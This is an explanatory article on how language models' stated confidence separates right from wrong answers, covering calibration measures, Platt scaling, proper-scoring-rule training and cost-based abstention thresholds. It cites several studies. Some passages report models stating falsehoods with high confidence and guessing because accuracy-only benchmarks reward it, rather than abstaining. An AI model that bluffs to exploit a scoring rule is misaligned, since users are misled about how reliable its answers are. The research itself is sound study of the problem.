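Claude Opus 5.5's and GPT-6.1 Sol's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, but the two models use the scale very differently. A user who accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 would keep 2% of Opus's answers and 55% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Setting a separate cut-off for each model would remove most of this difference. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and no cut-off would change that.

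A model's AUC on one task does little to predict its AUC on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked frontier models to identify an author's age group from writing. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was slightly more confident when wrong. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six developers answered questions whose evidence was hard to find. The models stated a confidence for 167 of their wrong answers, and in 72% of those it was about 80 or more out of 100.

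High accuracy makes a type 2 AUC hard to estimate, because the measure compares a model's confidence on correct answers with its confidence on errors. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.92 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for GPT-4.1-mini, but their accuracies on 108 questions imply only six and four errors, respectively. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUC is undefined.

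*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.90 for both JEV, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, and GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a similar model. GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.67 on the satellite questions, but the tasks are too different to attribute the gap to whether a model returns probabilities or text.

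The widest comparison, Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), covers 33 models from early 2026 or earlier. Cacioli asked each model to answer up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions and rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The type 2 AUC ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. A first version gave gpt-oss-120B an AUC of 0.53, because the software found no confidence number for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers and filled in 50. Without those values, the AUC is 0.80.

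Newer models often had higher AUCs, but for different reasons. The AUC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model made fewer confident errors. It correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older model had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70, and its confidence was hardly lower on the rest. The AUC also rose from 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.5, but the newer model corrected only 35% of such errors. Its confidence fell by about 8 points on those it still got wrong, so low confidence had become a better sign of a wrong answer.

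Cacioli had also tested 20 of these models by asking after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. How well a model's decisions separated right from wrong answers had no correlation with how well its stated confidence did (0.00). In three Gemma 3 models whose decisions passed a basic validity check, stated confidence was close to chance at separating right from wrong answers, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.57. The two tests differed in both questions and format, so the result doesn't show which difference caused the mismatch.

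## What the separation means for calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's stated probabilities and outcomes. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the statements it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be true. Calibration is separate from discrimination, because a model's confidence can rank its right answers above its wrong ones while its probabilities are all far too high or too low. Calibration also differs from the threshold.

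### Two ways to score a forecast

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort hypotheses into bins, often ten, by the probability the model gave them. In each bin, they take the gap between the average probability and the share of hypotheses that were true. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of hypotheses in each bin. Suppose a model assesses 100 hypotheses, half of them true. It gives 80% to 50 hypotheses, of which 35 are true, and 20% to the other 50, of which 15 are true. The gap is ten percentage points in both bins, so the ECE is 0.10.

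The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. In 1973 Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, split it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed share, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's observed share and the overall base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the test. In the example, reliability is 0.1² = 0.01, resolution is 0.2² = 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.25, which gives a Brier score of 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22.

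A forecaster who gives 50% to all 100 hypotheses is perfectly calibrated, because half of them are true. The ECE is 0, but the resolution is also 0, the AUC is 0.5 and the Brier score is 0.25. Another forecaster divides the hypotheses exactly as the model did but states 99% and 1% instead of 80% and 20%. This forecaster's AUC is 0.70, the same as the model's, but the Brier score is 0.29, worse than the first forecaster's.

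Resolution resembles discrimination but doesn't depend on which group of hypotheses gets the higher probability. If a forecaster swapped the two groups, giving 20% to the more likely hypotheses, the resolution would stay the same but the AUC would fall to 0.30.

### A wrong scale and a wrong offset

Signal detection theory shows what a calibrated judge should report. With equal spreads and equally common signal and noise, the correct log-odds at evidence x are the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, d' × x. Suppose a model instead reports

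reported log-odds = k × d' × x + b

A scale k above 1 makes every probability too extreme, and a k below 1 makes every probability too close to 0.5. The offset b pushes every probability towards yes or no. Either fault can occur at any level of d'.

Take a model with a d' of 2 and evidence of 0.5. The correct log-odds are 1, or a probability of 73%. With a scale of 3, the model reports log-odds of 3, or 95%. With a scale of 1 and an offset of −2, it reports log-odds of −1, or 27%. These are the results over all cases if the model says yes whenever its reported probability exceeds 50%:

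| | ECE | Brier score | AUC | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated (k = 1, b = 0) | 0 | 0.112 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Wrong scale (k = 3, b = 0) | 0.10 | 0.129 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Wrong offset (k = 1, b = −2) | 0.22 | 0.185 | 0.92 | 1 |

The model with the wrong scale has a neutral threshold but is poorly calibrated. The model with the wrong offset gives the same yes/no answers as Model A from the first section.

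Knowing c is not enough to work backwards to either fault. If the model says yes when its reported log-odds exceed a cut-off L, then

c = (L − b) / (k × d')

With a d' of 2, a c of 1 could come from an offset of −2, or from a scale of 3 and an offset of −6, which gives the same verdicts but different probabilities. The model could also be perfectly calibrated and say yes only when its probability is above 88%, where the log-odds are 2. That would be sensible if false alarms did about seven times as much harm as misses.

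### Repairing both faults with a straight line

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, corrects probabilities after the fact. Researchers take cases with known outcomes and fit a straight line that converts reported log-odds into better ones:

corrected log-odds = A × reported log-odds + B

For the model above, the right values are A = 1/k and B = −b/k, which turn k × d' × x + b back into d' × x. The model with a scale of 3 needs an A of 1/3, so its report of 95% becomes 73%. The model with an offset of −2 needs a B of 2. As long as A is positive, the cases stay in the same order and the AUC cannot change. Some of the authorship judgments in Laubrock's study would require a negative A, which reverses the order.

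The repair is complete only if the derivation's assumptions hold. If signal and noise have unequal spreads, the correct log-odds also contain a term in x², so a straight line can't match them. A change in the base rate also requires a new B. If signals fall from 50% of cases to 10%, every correct log-odds value falls by 2.20, and a line fitted to the old cases will give probabilities that are too high.

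### Good rankings, poor forecasts

The biology benchmark EDB-Bio shows how large these faults can be in practice. Igoe and colleagues scored each model's probabilities on 6,000 hypotheses, half of them true, and then repeated the scoring after Platt scaling. They fitted the line on half of the cases in each domain and applied it to the other half:

| | AUC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after Platt scaling |
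|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.661 | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.704 | 0.083 | 0.034 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.773 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.733 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, number output | 0.820 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

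GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but both had worse average Brier scores than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. Scores differed by domain. Opus 5 scored 0.202 on genetic associations, well below 0.25, but 0.338 on drug responses.

Both models, and Qwen3 with reasoning, tended to give hypotheses too low a probability. Their estimates were shifted towards "false" rather than squeezed towards 50%, although Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence. A model that gives a 10% probability to hypotheses that are true half the time is too sure that they are false. Telling the models to start from a prior of 50%, which should remove such a shift, improved calibration modestly but made discrimination worse.

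Platt scaling removed most of the deficit and changed no AUC by more than 0.003. The AUCs changed only because the scaling used a slightly different line for each half of the cases. Opus 5's Brier score fell by 0.077, closing about three quarters of the gap to the best recalibrated score in the table. The remaining quarter reflects weaker discrimination, which rescaling can't fix.

### Training with proper scoring rules

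Ibis0 is Qwen3 after training on a proper scoring rule, which is a score that a forecaster can optimise only by stating the true probability. The Brier score is one. If a statement is true with probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when q equals p. Two versions of Ibis0 were trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of one minus the squared error. The third, which outputs a number directly, was trained to minimise another proper score, the log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome).

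Training improved calibration in all three versions. The number-output version had the best AUC and Brier score, while the other two had lower calibration error. The results of some test cases, including 53% of the genetic ones, had appeared as findings in the training data. Removing all these cases changed the trained models' average Brier score by at most 0.005.

To see what carries over to a new field, Igoe and colleagues trained the number-output version on two domains and tested it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in reliability from training on all three domains, but at most 10% of the improvement in resolution, with margins of error that include zero or lie below it. The model had learned how extreme its probabilities should be, but not which hypotheses were more likely to be true. On the unseen genetic domain, its Brier score was 0.299, again worse than always answering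 50%.

The researchers acknowledge that even the transfer of calibration may depend on the benchmark's design. Half of the hypotheses are true in every domain, so a model that has learned to centre its forecasts on 50% will look well calibrated in all of them. In a field where only 10% of hypotheses are true, centring on 50% would produce an offset fault of 2.20.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues applied the Brier score to a model's confidence in its own answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Their reward subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence q:

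reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A model might seem able to exploit this by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong with a confidence of 0, which makes the penalty zero. But an answer that is right with probability p, stated with confidence p, earns p² on average, so the likeliest answer always pays best. The log loss lacks this property. With it, an answer that is 30% likely to be right earns 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

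The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs to create uncertainty:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Ordinary reward, average word probability as confidence | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
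| Ordinary reward, probe as confidence | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.24 |

After ordinary training, the model's figures match those of a model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer. The last two rows show that better discrimination doesn't guarantee better calibration. Word probabilities ranked the answers best but were far too high, while the probe was much better calibrated but barely ranked the answers. The Brier term improved both discrimination and calibration, though a constant confidence of 62% would already have had a Brier score of 0.24.

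On six other question sets, transfer showed the opposite pattern from EDB-Bio. The AUC hardly fell, from 0.69 to 0.68, but the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Judging one's own answers may be a more general skill than ranking biological hypotheses. The question sets also differ in difficulty, so confidence levels that suit one will be too high or too low for another.

Proper scoring rules also help to explain why base models are often well calibrated. Pretraining minimises log loss on the next word, and log loss is a proper scoring rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints charts from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions match its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely after it.

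### From a probability to a decision

A calibrated probability makes it simple to take costs into account. The cost rule from the first section becomes a cut-off on p, the probability that a case is a signal. If a false alarm costs C_FA and a miss costs C_miss, acting is better when

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

Base rates don't appear in this formula because p already includes them. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give the example of a university deciding whether to support a student at risk of dropping out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the university should offer support once the probability of dropping out exceeds 9.1%. Medicine has used such reasoning since at least 1959. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) points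 out that a low probability of disease can still mean "high risk" if missing the disease would do enough harm.

A scale fault that is harmless at one cut-off can cause errors at another. Tripling the log-odds never moves a probability across 50%, so it doesn't affect decisions when both errors are equally bad. But if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is one third. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) works through this case for medical screening. A patient whose true probability is 40% should count as positive, but a model that triples the log-odds reports 22.9% and misses the patient.

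Calibrated probabilities still work when the relative harm of false positives and false negatives changes, because only the cut-off has to move. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) adds that if the relative harm never changes, a classifier needs to be calibrated only at its cut-off, but it may then be very unreliable at any other.

The same rule tells a model when to answer and when to say "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a positive expected score when

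p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. A penalty of 1 gives a cut-off of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) restates the scores as losses from a perfect result. An abstention then costs 1 point and an error costs 1/(1 − t), or 10 points at a cut-off of 90%.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues proposed this scoring as a remedy for hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that models state confidently. They trace them to two causes, which correspond roughly to discrimination and threshold.

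The first arises in pretraining. A calibrated base model will produce invalid statements at a rate at least about twice its error rate in telling valid statements from invalid ones. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. If 20% of birthdays in the training data appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The second cause makes hallucinations persist after post-training. A test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else sets t to 0, so guessing always scores better than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined score answers this way. They suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust to it.

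*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. o4-mini still had slightly higher accuracy. When the instructions stated the scoring, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. Its lower accuracy without those instructions came from its threshold for answering, not from a lack of knowledge.

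### Whether models follow stated costs

The first large tests found almost no response to penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, but the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At the higher penalties, they would have scored better by answering nothing.

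Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models for their confidence, so they could separate poor estimates from poor decisions. In the ten models they tested, neither stated confidence nor the abstention rate changed much as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. The researchers then replaced the models' decisions with those obtained by applying the optimal cut-off to their stated confidence. This improved every model's score on very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17.

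Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful confidence but fail to act on it. Their results also show poor calibration, with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85 on these questions. Even with the optimal cut-off, all ten models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A correct rule for when to answer cannot make up for confidence this inaccurate. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reported 89% confidence on average and was wrong on most of the answers it gave at that level.

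Some frontier models do respond to stakes, though too weakly. In the SimpleQA study, Kalai and colleagues stated cut-offs of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90% to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the cut-off rose, but at 75% and 90% all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. A simple check improved their scores at every cut-off. The model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. At 0%, where abstaining never improves the score, it chose the better answer instead. The three studies used different models, questions and wordings, so they don't show why these models were more responsive than those in the earlier tests.

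Yamin and colleagues tested the decision rule on six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They first asked for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, without mentioning costs. In a fresh conversation, they gave the same evidence with one of five pairs of costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. When the models answered without reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Written reasoning reduced that share to 5–8% in three of the larger models.

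When the models answered without reasoning, mentioning costs also changed the probabilities they gave, by 0.16 to 0.24 more than chance variation would explain. Costs should change only the cut-off, because the harm a dropout would cause is not evidence that the student will drop out. Someone who saw only the decisions could not tell whether the probabilities or the cut-off had changed.

### Training models to apply a cut-off

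Training can reduce both faults. Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the models to keep their original probability and choose the action it implied. After this training, the three models that had already reasoned fairly coherently misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when they used written reasoning and the training data had included that kind of payoff. They did worse on other kinds. The training makes a model's decisions consistent with its own probabilities, but it doesn't make those probabilities accurate.

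A second test measured whether the models detected when no cut-off could exist. In half of the cases, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Before training, models that answered without reasoning correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six did so in at least 93%.

Mohamadi and colleagues instead built the penalty into reinforcement learning, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed loss for an error. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics with different penalties:

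| Penalty in training | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4% | almost none | 88.6% |
| 10 | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

With a penalty of 10 points per error, the first copy would lose an average of 0.25 points per question and the second would gain 0.35. But because the second copy is more cautious, the share of questions it answers correctly is about 26 percentage points lower. Too large a penalty can remove the incentive to try. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain from every question.

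Each copy has one threshold built in. A single model trained to use the penalty given in the prompt adjusted in the right direction, but only weakly, and did not match the separate copies. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a model for calibrated confidence, using a reward like that of Damani and colleagues. This should avoid the problem, because a program can apply any cut-off to the model's probabilities. With the optimal cut-offs, however, the model matched their copies only when errors carried no penalty and scored lower at every other penalty, especially the high ones. At a penalty of 10 the cut-off is 91%, so the model must distinguish answers that are 85% likely to be right from those that are 95% likely, and a low average calibration error doesn't guarantee that it can.
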